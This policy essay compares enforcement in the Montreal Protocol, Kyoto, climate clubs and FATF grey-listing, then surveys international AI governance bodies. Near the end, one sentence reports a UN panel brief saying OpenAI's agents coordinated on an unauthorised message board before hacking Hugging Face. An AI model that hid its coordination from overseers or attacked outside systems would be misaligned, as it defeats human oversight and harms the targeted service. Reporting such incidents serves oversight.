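The treaty limits both the production and the consumption of CFCs and related chemicals. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't meet its limit by closing its factories and buying from abroad. The trade ban (UNEP, *Article 4*) required members to stop importing the first group of controlled substances from non-parties (states that hadn't joined) in 1990 and to stop exporting those substances to them in 1993. The ban also covers products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Negotiators considered including products made with CFCs but no longer containing them. Customs officers can't see how a factory cleaned a circuit board, for example, and experts judged the idea impracticable, according to the economist Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008).

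Two clauses make the ban depend on a state's conduct as well as its membership. A non-party is exempt if the members find, from data it submits, that it fully complies with the controls. A state that has joined the treaty but rejects a later control counts as a non-party for that substance, so it can't accept only the easier controls and keep trading in the rest.

The parties added a reward in 1990, when they agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into it, and it covers the extra cost of complying in developing countries, for example when a refrigerator factory switches to a different coolant. Developing countries also had until 2010 to end most CFC production, while rich countries had until 1996. India, which was planning to expand its CFC industry, at first resisted joining, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.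 China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, both after the parties had agreed to the Fund.

The payments are now shrinking. The parties gave the Fund a record $965 million for 2024–2026, but in November 2026 they agreed on only $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of it carried over from earlier budgets (allAfrica's *Rwanda*). During the talks, allAfrica reported that the treaty's expert panel put the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, so the agreed amount is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate. If developing countries start to miss their targets over the next few years, that will be some evidence of how much their compliance depended on the money.

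### When joining starts to pay

A trade ban by a handful of countries hurts mainly those countries. Barrett later built a model of how this changes as membership grows, and lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out its payoffs. A country that joins loses its trade in the controlled goods with everyone still outside, while a country that stays out loses its trade with everyone inside. Let n be the number of other countries, z the number of them that have joined, t the value of trade with each one, and c the cost of cutting emissions minus the country's own benefit from its cut. Joining pays when

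t × z > t × (n − z) + c, which is the same as z > n/2 + c/(2t).

Suppose there are 101 equal countries, so n = 100. Cutting its emissions costs a country 12 and gives every country, including itself, a health benefit of 2. The world gains 202 from the cut, but the country that makes it is 10 worse off, so c = 10. Trade with each of the other countries is worth 0.25. A country gets the same benefit from other countries' cuts whether or not it joins, so that benefit doesn't affect the comparison.

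| Others that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 + 12.5 = 22.5 | 12.5 |
| 70 | 10 + 7.5 = 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 90 | 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 | 22.5 |

In the model, the tipping point is 70 member countries. Above it, every remaining country is better off joining, and each new member increases the losses from staying out. Below it, the trade ban discourages countries from joining, because a new member would lose more than an outsider. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which every country joins and one in which none does.

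Payments make the good outcome easier to reach. If a fund covers 8 of the 12, c falls to 2 and the tipping point drops from 70 to 54. But payments alone can't lower the tipping point below half of the trade, even if they cover the whole net cost.

Real countries differ in market size, so the share of the market inside the treaty matters more than the number of members. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once it had been ratified by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. With the United States and Western Europe as members from the start, countries outside the treaty faced a small and shrinking market. All 198 possible parties have since joined. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* describes the same feedback in the MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships, whose specifications now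 cover more than 99 per cent of the oil that tankers carry.

A threat to ban trade only works if others believe it. Here members had their own reasons to carry out the ban. Otherwise, factories could have moved to non-parties and sold CFCs back to the members, which would have undone the cuts and hurt the members' own industries. Barrett calls this leakage, and thinks the wish to prevent it made the threat credible. He also says that members never had to impose the restrictions. This is what would happen if the threat worked, but it makes the ban's effect hard to measure, as with the American sanctions that may have kept allies from starting nuclear programmes.

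### Tighter limits and help for latecomers

The original treaty called for CFC use to fall by only half over about a decade. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who helped negotiate it, called this "start and strengthen", according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*. A clause on adjustments made the treaty unusually easy to strengthen. Two thirds of the parties can tighten the limits on a substance the treaty already covers, provided they include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other parties. The new limits normally bind every party, including those that voted against them, six months after official notice, and no parliament has to ratify them.

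Adding a new substance still takes an amendment that each state must ratify. The parties adopted one in 2016, the Kigali Amendment, to cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacements for CFCs that don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. So far 176 of the 198 parties have ratified it. Its trade ban doesn't start until 2033, so most of them ratified long before they could lose any trade under it.

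In practice the parties have always decided by consensus. UNEP reported in July 2026 that a contested seat on the treaty's Implementation Committee might force the first vote in the protocol's history. This committee of ten parties handles breaches. A country that expects to miss a target can report itself, or the secretariat or another party can raise the case. The committee looks for an agreed solution, usually a plan with dates, and recommends to the full meeting of the parties how to respond. The parties can offer money and technical help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's treaty rights, including its right to trade in controlled substances with members.

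Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it warned that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other parties supported aid for it but also restricted its exports of the chemicals. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late, and foreign governments paid part of the cost. Most of this fits what Chayes and Chayes call management, though Russia also knew that the others could restrict its trade further.

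### The return of CFC-11

Estimates of the share of ozone-depleting substances that countries have phased out range from 98 per cent (Jenish, *Lessons for COP30*, 2025) to 99.5 per cent (KT Press, *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions*, 2026). The New Indian Express expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over Antarctica.

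The worst known breach involved CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam leaks less of the gas as it empties, so the amount in the air should have fallen faster each year. Instead, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Annual emissions had risen by an estimated 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, to 25 per cent above the 2002–2012 average.

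Changes in air circulation can also slow the decline, and their simulations suggested this might account for up to half of the apparent rise. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50 per cent, which pointed to a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with other industrial chemicals that come largely from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

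A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mostly to the area around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The study combined frequent measurements from one station in South Korea and one in Japan with wind data to work out where the polluted air had come from. A 2018 field investigation by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by Chinese foam makers.

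China announced new inspections and stricter enforcement, and emissions fell sharply. The figures below come from *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) by NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency.

| Period | World emissions of CFC-11 (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world: to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
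| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

World emissions fell by 26 per cent between 2018 and 2019, and NOAA (2021) described the episode as a major test that the treaty appeared to have passed. Eastern China accounts for about 60 per cent of the fall, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Nobody has located the rest, because too few stations measure the air near other possible sources.

It's less certain that exposure caused the fall. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) says only that "perhaps" prompt reporting and action in China did. It also infers that production in eastern China declined during 2017 and 2018, so some of the fall may have come before the breach became public in May 2018. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if the biggest drop came in the year after the discovery for unrelated reasons. The other parties imposed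 no trade penalty. The offenders seem to have been companies evading Chinese law, and once scientists had shown where to look, Beijing had good reason to stop them.

The treaty's reporting system missed all of this, since it relies on figures from governments and has no inspectors. NOAA and AGAGE, a separate scientific network, made the discovery. Together they sample the air at 13 remote sites for the global estimates. Even with these networks, about six years passed between the start of the rise and its publication. By 2019 the illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in foam and other products, and much of that will leak out over the coming decades. An AI developer's training run releases no gas that a foreign observatory could detect, so secret training might go unnoticed for longer.

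Smaller discrepancies remain. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, an ingredient of CFC-11, more than a decade after the deadline for ending most uses that release it. Companies may still use controlled substances as raw material for other chemicals. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* suggests that unreported CFC production connected with this exemption has grown. An exemption for harmless uses is reasonable, but it can make violations easier to hide.

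### Would CFCs have disappeared anyway?

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the treaty at first only recorded what governments were already willing to do. They studied 61 countries in the late 1980s, before the treaty's limits took hold, and found that the cuts fitted a model in which each country considers only its own interest. Richer countries, which could better afford to protect their citizens' health, cut more. Earlier US policy is some evidence for their argument, since the United States banned CFCs from most aerosol sprays in 1978, nine years before the treaty.

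A related objection is that compliance was cheap. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that companies had reasonable substitutes, and that the benefits of acting exceeded the costs for most countries, by enough that some influential ones could justify acting alone. Barrett, who gives the treaty much of the credit, agrees that the starting conditions were unusually favourable. The damage from ozone loss was large, and the cost of replacing CFCs was modest. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty created a new market for them to replace the one they lost.

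These objections are strongest for the first cuts in rich countries. Even there, governments were negotiating the treaty for much of the period that Murdoch and Sandler studied, so companies may have cut early because they expected limits. Murdoch and Sandler's data also can't explain why the parties later moved from halving CFCs to eliminating them, or why the cuts spread to poorer countries. India and China could have cut CFCs without a treaty if that had served their interests, but India planned to produce more.

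Chemical companies still had to develop the substitutes, and binding deadlines meant that anyone who did so would have customers, so the low cost was partly a result of the treaty. Even in 2012, companies were making CFC-11 illegally, which they would hardly have done if the alternatives had been just as cheap and good in every use.

The treaty probably did little to start the decline in rich countries, but a lot to complete it and extend it to the rest of the world. It's much harder to say how much of this came from the trade ban and how much from the Fund, because India and China faced both at about the same time. Cheap substitutes and payments made the compliance condition easier to meet by keeping the gain from cheating small enough that a fairly narrow trade ban could outweigh it.

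### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is the obvious comparison because it also set national targets for gases that mix throughout the atmosphere. Industrial countries promised to cut greenhouse gases by about 5 per cent on average for 2008–2012, while developing countries accepted no limits. The treaty had a compliance committee but no trade ban, and states could stay out or leave without penalty. The United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its target. In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it was leaving, and it faced no penalty.

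Kyoto had a penalty for members that missed their targets. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But that country also had to agree to its own limit for the next period, so it could demand one that was 130 tonnes looser, or miss the target again and carry the penalty forward. The parties never made the penalty legally binding. The committee could also bar a country from trading emission permits, but Barrett doubts that other members would have wanted this. If a big seller lost its right to trade, buyers would pay more for permits because of another country's breach.

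Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, where the injured party imposes the penalty. When the United States kept its illegal steel tariffs, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to start.

Kyoto's rewards also went wrong in at least one case. Factories that make a common refrigerant also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and Kyoto let them earn credits for not releasing it. Barrett cites an estimate that these credits could bring in almost twice as much as the refrigerant itself, so companies had a reason to make more refrigerant to have more HFC-23 to destroy. The Multilateral Fund avoids much of this problem by basing payments on the cost of switching, rather than on the amount of pollution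 avoided.

The comparison doesn't prove that a trade ban would have saved Kyoto. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, whereas one fairly small industry made CFCs. With a serious penalty attached, many governments would probably have refused to sign or demanded weaker targets, as Downs and colleagues would predict. Almost any product also takes energy to make, so a ban would have had to cover goods according to how factories made them, a kind of ban that experts had judged impracticable for CFCs.

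### A club with tariffs

William Nordhaus proposed a way around that difficulty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of the club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them. Customs officers then need to know only which country a product comes from. *Earth stewardship* describes the idea as similar to the Montreal Protocol's strategy, in which members give each other trade benefits that outsiders can't get.

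Nordhaus tested the club in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Without tariffs, only coalitions that cut emissions very little were stable. With a tariff of a few per cent, most regions joined at a carbon price of $25 a tonne. At $100 a tonne, even a 10 per cent tariff didn't bring every region in. Downs and colleagues found the same trade-off between ambition and temptation in their tariff example.

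The result depends on several assumptions. Each region acts as a single decision-maker that weighs only its own economic gains and losses, and it decides once, knowing what everything will cost. Members keep the promised carbon price, so the model covers countries that stay out but not countries that join and cheat. Up to a point, tariffs benefit the members that impose them by pushing down the price of imports, which makes members willing to punish outsiders. Outsiders do not retaliate.

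The last assumption is probably the weakest. Barrett warns that a broad trade penalty for an agreement that outsiders consider unfair could start a trade war, and that a threat becomes less believable as it becomes more severe. The Montreal Protocol largely avoided these problems because its ban covered only a small class of goods and the Fund addressed much of the complaint about fairness. A club that put tariffs on all American or Chinese goods could expect tariffs in return, and some of its members might leave before the penalty had any effect.

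## Money laundering: public listing by the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gets governments to change their laws without tariffs, fines or a treaty. It sets standards against money laundering, which means hiding the criminal origin of money, and against the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, and it now has about 40 members. More than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow its standards, most of them through regional bodies that work in the same way. The FATF's main penalty is to publish a country's name. The success of this penalty may be partly due to the FATF's field, since trade and finance treaties did best in Hoffman and colleagues' pooled results.

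### From an evaluation to a list

The standards consist of 40 recommendations. For example, each country should make laundering a crime and require its banks to find out who really owns an account and report suspicious transactions. Experts from other countries evaluate each country about once every ten years. The evaluation produces two sets of grades, described in *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025). The grades for technical compliance mostly reflect whether the country has the laws and powers that each recommendation calls for, while those for effectiveness reflect whether its system achieves 11 outcomes in practice.

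A country with a poor report usually has about a year to fix the problems. If it doesn't, the members can put it on the grey list. Countries on this list have promised to correct their deficiencies by agreed deadlines, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). The black list, which is for more serious cases, contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to have banks make extra checks on business with Myanmar.

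The FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on its grey list in October 2024, and the country agreed to an action plan on supervision, investigations and information about company owners. In June 2026 the FATF decided that the country had substantially completed the plan. After inspectors visited to check that the reforms were real, the members removed it from the list on 30 October (allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026)). The grey list had 22 names in February (Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026)) and has 18 after the changes in June and October.

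The FATF's founders didn't plan its public listing system. According to Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, the members couldn't even agree in 1991 to publish a list of countries with good systems. They first listed non-members in 2000, named more than 20 within two years, and then stopped adding names, largely because the World Bank and the IMF objected. The present system dates from 2010.

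Countries seem to respond to the evaluations. Fracassi and colleagues find that over 85 per cent of the improvement in compliance comes in the three years between a country's evaluation and its follow-up report, and less than 15 per cent in the seven years when nobody is assessing it. Compliance therefore improves about 13 times as fast per year under review. The FATF revises its tests between rounds, which may hide some progress in the years without assessment, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

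### How banks make a listing costly

A grey listing doesn't prohibit any transactions, but it can still be costly because banks in small countries depend on accounts with big foreign banks to send and receive money abroad. The FATF says it doesn't call for extra checks on every customer connected to a grey-listed country, and National Law Review notes that American banks' duties come from US law. But suppose a New York bank earns $200,000 a year from a foreign bank's account and spends $100,000 checking it. If a listing raises the cost of the checks to $250,000, the New York bank loses money on the account and may close it, even if it thinks the customer is honest. Banks call this de-risking. Investors may also use the list to judge quickly which countries are risky.

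Enforcement by private markets avoids the vetoes that protected some violators of the nuclear and chemical weapons rules. The FATF's members still have to agree to list a country, but after that no government can stop a foreign bank from closing an account. The FATF can't control how severe the penalty is either, so it can't spare a country that it only meant to encourage.

### How much money stays away

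*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) is the best-known test of this mechanism. It used quarterly data from 2010 to 2015 and found that cross-border bank liabilities, mainly deposits and debt, were about 15 per cent lower while a country was listed.

Case-Ruchala and Nance reran the analysis with a larger sample. The data covered 47 listed countries, but Morse's calculation left out every quarter in which any control variable, such as inflation or public debt, was missing, so only 10 listed countries remained. With all 47 and no controls, the fall shrank to about 3 per cent, which could be due to chance. The missing controls probably don't explain the difference, because removing them from the small sample hardly changed Morse's result. Case-Ruchala and Nance also found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment. But the lack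 of a significant effect is only limited evidence against Morse's estimate. A later version of the analysis, with more years and a better method for countries listed at different times, gives a range from a 35 per cent fall to a 26 per cent rise, which easily includes that estimate.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by two IMF economists (Kida and Paetzold 2021), gives the largest estimate. It estimates that grey-listing cuts capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5. Foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fall by roughly 3 per cent of GDP. The paper covers 81 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, of which 28 had been on the grey list. Because there were 2,842 possible control variables, far too many to choose by hand, it uses a method called double-selection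 lasso. This picks the variables that best predict capital inflows and those that best predict a listing, then controls for both sets in an ordinary regression.

The figure refers to quarterly GDP, so the loss in one quarter is about 1.9 per cent of a year's output. That is still very large, since only about a quarter of emerging economies suffered a bigger quarterly drop during the global financial crisis. The estimate covers the period from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after, so it may include the effects of other problems in the country. When Kida and Paetzold counted only one quarter on either side, the effect fell to 4.8 per cent.

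Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to isolate the effect of the listing itself by looking for a sudden break in financial flows on the date the FATF published it. They found that inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 per cent of quarterly GDP at that point. Their estimates over longer periods range from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent.

| Study | What it measured | Estimated effect of listing |
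|---|---|---|
| Morse | Cross-border bank liabilities, 10 listed countries | Fall of about 15 per cent |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | The same, 47 listed countries | No significant effect |
| Kida and Paetzold | All capital inflows | Fall of 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank and capital inflows | Fall of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP |

The lowest of the significant estimates is probably the best guide to what the listing adds, because a recession or a banking scandal is unlikely to begin on the day the FATF publishes its list. That estimate excludes any money that left earlier, when banks expected the listing. The effects also differ widely between countries. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, compared countries on the FATF's early blacklist with weighted mixes of other countries that had followed a similar path before the listing,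 and found that GDP per head suffered in only a third of the blacklisted countries. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the losses are concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in economies more open to trade.

They also find that a country recovers only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows after it leaves the list, probably because a bank that has closed an account is slow to reopen it. This gives countries a stronger reason to avoid being listed but a weaker reason to reform once they are. A country that has lost inflows worth 2 per cent of quarterly GDP can expect reform to recover only 0.8 to 1.4 per cent of quarterly GDP.

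### Many new laws

Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Nershi calculates that 96 per cent of states now largely meet the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its 40 recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012.

Listing was one of several pressures on states to reform. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, and the United States pressed hard for such laws. Some scholars whom Case-Ruchala and Nance review think the FATF works mainly through persuasion, expert advice and embarrassment. The concentration of reforms around evaluations is as consistent with those explanations as with fear of how markets would react.

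Fear of a listing can also lead countries to change their laws, even if a listing would do little actual harm. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of a blacklisting concentrated minds like a gun to the head. A finance minister doesn't know in advance whether a listing will cost the country 1 per cent of quarterly GDP or 10, and passing a new law is a fairly easy way to reduce that risk. The threat may therefore change more laws than the average cost of a listing would justify, much as American nuclear sanctions seem to have worked mainly as a threat.

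### Did the laws reduce laundering?

The FATF's own grades give reason to doubt that countries use the laws they pass. Its president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries had received the lowest grade for effectiveness (The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). Many of these countries have passed the required laws. Passing a law takes a vote in parliament, while enforcing it takes trained investigators, independent courts and a willingness to prosecute powerful people. Countries can be listed for failing at either, but a government that wants to get off the list quickly will start with passing laws, because that is easier to do and easier for evaluators to check.

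Fracassi and colleagues have the best evidence on whether evaluations change more than countries' laws. The FATF sets its schedule years ahead, so they could compare countries already evaluated with countries still waiting. In the four years after an evaluation, authorities detected and pursued 31 per cent more money laundering. Trade with other countries fell by about 4 per cent, while foreign direct investment rose by about 8 per cent. They found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud.

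The rise in detection is a change in what police and prosecutors do, which is more than many of the treaties in the pooled results have been shown to achieve. But it isn't evidence that there is less laundering, because authorities could catch 31 per cent more by looking harder while the total stays the same. The lack of an effect on other crimes isn't conclusive either. Crime data are poor, four years may be too short to see an effect, and better policing can raise recorded crime while reducing actual crime.

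Ronald Pol, a researcher, judged these rules more harshly, asking in 2020 whether they were the world's least effective policy experiment. By his main figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, or 0.1 per cent, while banks and other businesses spend over $300 billion on compliance. Fracassi and colleagues cite other estimates of the intercepted share, which go up to 1.1 per cent. In an abstract reproduced in The Jolly Contrarian's *Anti-money laundering*, Pol admits that the data are poorly validated and that the findings "cannot be definitive".

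Even if the 0.1 per cent is right, it measures only seizures, and the rules could also work by making laundering harder. If they forced criminals to pay launderers an extra 5 per cent on $3 trillion, that would cost the criminals $150 billion a year, 50 times what the authorities seize, and none of it would appear in Pol's figure. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of this deterrent effect. The system's costs are easier to see, so its defenders should probably bear the burden of proof.

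Many firms seem to follow the rules only on paper. In field experiments, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman approached financial firms around the world, posing as clients who should have aroused suspicion. Many firms offered to help anyway, and mentioning the FATF's rules made no significant difference. Criminals have also become faster. Thomson said that in Thailand stolen money can leave the financial system within three to five minutes, while victims take 20 hours on average to notice the fraud.

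The FATF is therefore the clearest example of high compliance with doubtful effect. The same was true of the whaling quotas, but they required almost nothing, whereas the FATF requires a lot and can verify only some of it well. The FATF recognised this problem and added effectiveness grades to its evaluations in 2014, which have at least shown the gap between compliance and effect. An AI body that graded countries or companies on their safety documents would probably get more documents, as the Seoul deadline did.

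### Poor countries and powerful members

Critics say the system is unfair to poorer states. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries that the FATF has listed at some point. In mid-2025, twelve of the countries on the list were African and three were from the Global North. *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2024) finds that large, wealthy, white-majority countries receive more favourable evaluations. Al-Jarani argues that developing countries can't spare the resources for the FATF's rules but adopt them because they fear being blacklisted.

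Rich countries can afford better systems, so their better grades don't prove bias. Fracassi and colleagues also find that wealth and size are the main predictors of compliance, which they attribute to high fixed costs. A small country needs a financial intelligence unit and specialised prosecutors just as a large one does. But even if this explains the grades, much of the complaint still stands. If countries fail because they lack money, Chayes and Chayes would say they need help, and a listing that drives away foreign capital makes them poorer.

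In response to this criticism, the FATF has since 2024 normally considered the least developed countries for listing only if they pose a significant risk. Those that pose such a risk get two years to improve instead of one. In October 2026 its members agreed on tailored assessments for countries with little capacity, so that these countries can start with the reforms that matter most (The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026)). However, Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen are still on the grey list, and a warning to investors seems to add little in countries with such severe problems.

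The evidence on leniency towards powerful members is mixed. Neither a US alliance nor FATF membership is enough to keep a country off the list. At least eighteen US allies have been on it, according to a Lawfare review of Morse's book on the lists, and the FATF has grey-listed its members Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. In 2000 it also threatened to suspend Austria, which then abolished its anonymous savings accounts.

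The FATF has never listed China or any G7 country. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for knowing who owns American companies, but the FATF did not list it. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix the ownership problem, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it in 2025. The FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and plans to publish it in December. Given the exemption, a good grade on company ownership would be hard to defend. The FATF's members suspended Russia in 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine, but they decide by consensus and have put it on neither list.

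Even if the FATF listed the United States, the threat would be weak, because foreign banks need dollars far more than they need customers in Haiti. An AI body that listed the United States would face the same problem.

### Charities

The rules have also harmed organisations they were never meant to target. The FATF's recommendation on nonprofits used to describe them as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists, and some governments cited it to justify tight controls on groups they disliked. Banks have closed or delayed the accounts of charities that work in places such as Syria, where a small transfer can require a lot of checking. As part of its work on the FATF's influence, ECNL (2026), a European centre for nonprofit law, surveyed partner organisations from Central Europe to Central Asia about their experiences of foreign-agent laws and cross-border repression. A survey of partners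 can show that such harm occurs but not how common it is.

In 2016 the FATF stopped describing nonprofits as particularly vulnerable, and in 2023 it told countries to limit their measures to the nonprofits at risk. It also asks governments not to let the extra checks on Myanmar disrupt humanitarian aid, the work of legitimate nonprofits or the money that migrants send home. These changes are sensible, but they are only requests, and the penalty depends on banks, which earn little from charities and risk large fines by serving them. This makes it hard for the FATF to limit how far the banks go, and other bodies that leave enforcement to private firms would have the same difficulty.

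### Airlines

Aviation has a similar system with a more direct penalty. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes serious concerns, but it can't ground airlines. The United States separately assesses countries whose airlines fly there or want to. If a country fails, its airlines can keep their American routes but can't add new ones, and US airlines can't sell seats on their flights. Mexico lost its top rating in 2021 and got it back in 2023 after changing its aviation law and strengthening its regulator. The penalty is narrow and ends when the country passes, whereas a grey-listed country has to wait for each bank to reconsider. Regulators can also count crashes, which makes it much easier to tell whether aviation is getting safer than whether criminals are laundering less money. Like the FATF's lists, though,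 the American rating only has force because the country that issues it controls a market that others badly want to enter.

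## The international AI bodies that exist or have been proposed

States have set up several international AI bodies, mostly to study, discuss or recommend. None of them controls anything like access to the American air travel market, or the access to foreign banks that gives the FATF's lists their force. The table compares the main bodies with a Chinese proposal and with the institution that Finland and Norway called for in September 2026.

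| Body | Sets standards | Verifies | Punishes or rewards | Known effect on a frontier AI outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No | No | No | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No | None |
| International Telecommunication Union | Voluntary technical standards | Testing system in development | Only indirectly, through market access | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding but general principles | Members report on themselves | No | None |
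| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared testing methods | Only with developers' consent | No | None by the network itself |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as China proposed it | Would help align national rules | No | Help for developing countries | None |
| US-China incident channel | No | No | No | None |
| Institution in the September call | Yes | Would "enable" it | Not mentioned | Doesn't exist yet |

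### The United Nations

The General Assembly created both UN bodies in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and assesses evidence for governments, somewhat as the UN's climate panel does. In September 2026 it published a brief on AI agents and the loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board before they hacked Hugging Face in July.

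Governments benefit from having an account of an accident from someone other than the company responsible. But the panel reviews existing research and can't demand a developer's logs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has encouraged experts from frontier companies to engage with the panel (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026), but their participation is voluntary.

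The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting whose first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of the dialogue and the panel, told Stokel-Walker that recent political pressure probably won't change anything material at the UN in the short run. The first scheduled chance to give either body more power is a review in 2027 or 2028. Member states could propose a resolution sooner, but General Assembly resolutions don't bind states on matters like this.

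Oweke also complains that technology companies ask governments to act together on safety but don't participate meaningfully when the UN discusses it. The companies may have judged that the UN has little power over AI. Nighat Dad, who has served on the scientific panel, says the power to slow or stop AI development lies with a handful of companies and the few governments that host them.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which writes technical standards, probably has the most practical route to influence of any UN agency. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a March 2025 ITU standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build products on. The standard's backers are turning it into a shared testing system. ITU standards are voluntary, but under World Trade Organization rules, members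 are generally expected to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. The benchmark could therefore become a condition for selling AI in many countries, though so far it does not seem to have changed what frontier developers do.

### A treaty, a network and a Chinese proposal

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the treaty must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's duties or take other suitable measures.

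Frontier developers mostly fall in the second group, so the treaty adds little to what national law already requires of them. It also lets members exempt activities that protect national security, and it leaves out research on systems that nobody can use yet, unless testing might interfere with human rights. Members report to a conference of the parties, which can't fine anyone. The United States and Britain were among the first to sign, but a signature alone doesn't make the duties binding. Like the tobacco convention, the treaty has legal force but no penalties. Its duties are much vaguer than a ban on cigarette advertising.

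National AI safety institutes employ people with the technical skills to test models, which most diplomats lack. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to link such institutes in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The UK government said at the time that members would share information about models' capabilities and risks, and would monitor particular incidents.

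A single institute can affect what a developer does. Britain's, for example, took part in the long testing of Fable 5 before its release. But an institute needs the developer to grant access and the developer's government to allow it. Until October 2026, the Trump administration was blocking American companies from giving the British institute early access to new models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. One decision in Washington could therefore stop close allies with a signed statement of intent from checking American models, and those allies had no way to appeal.

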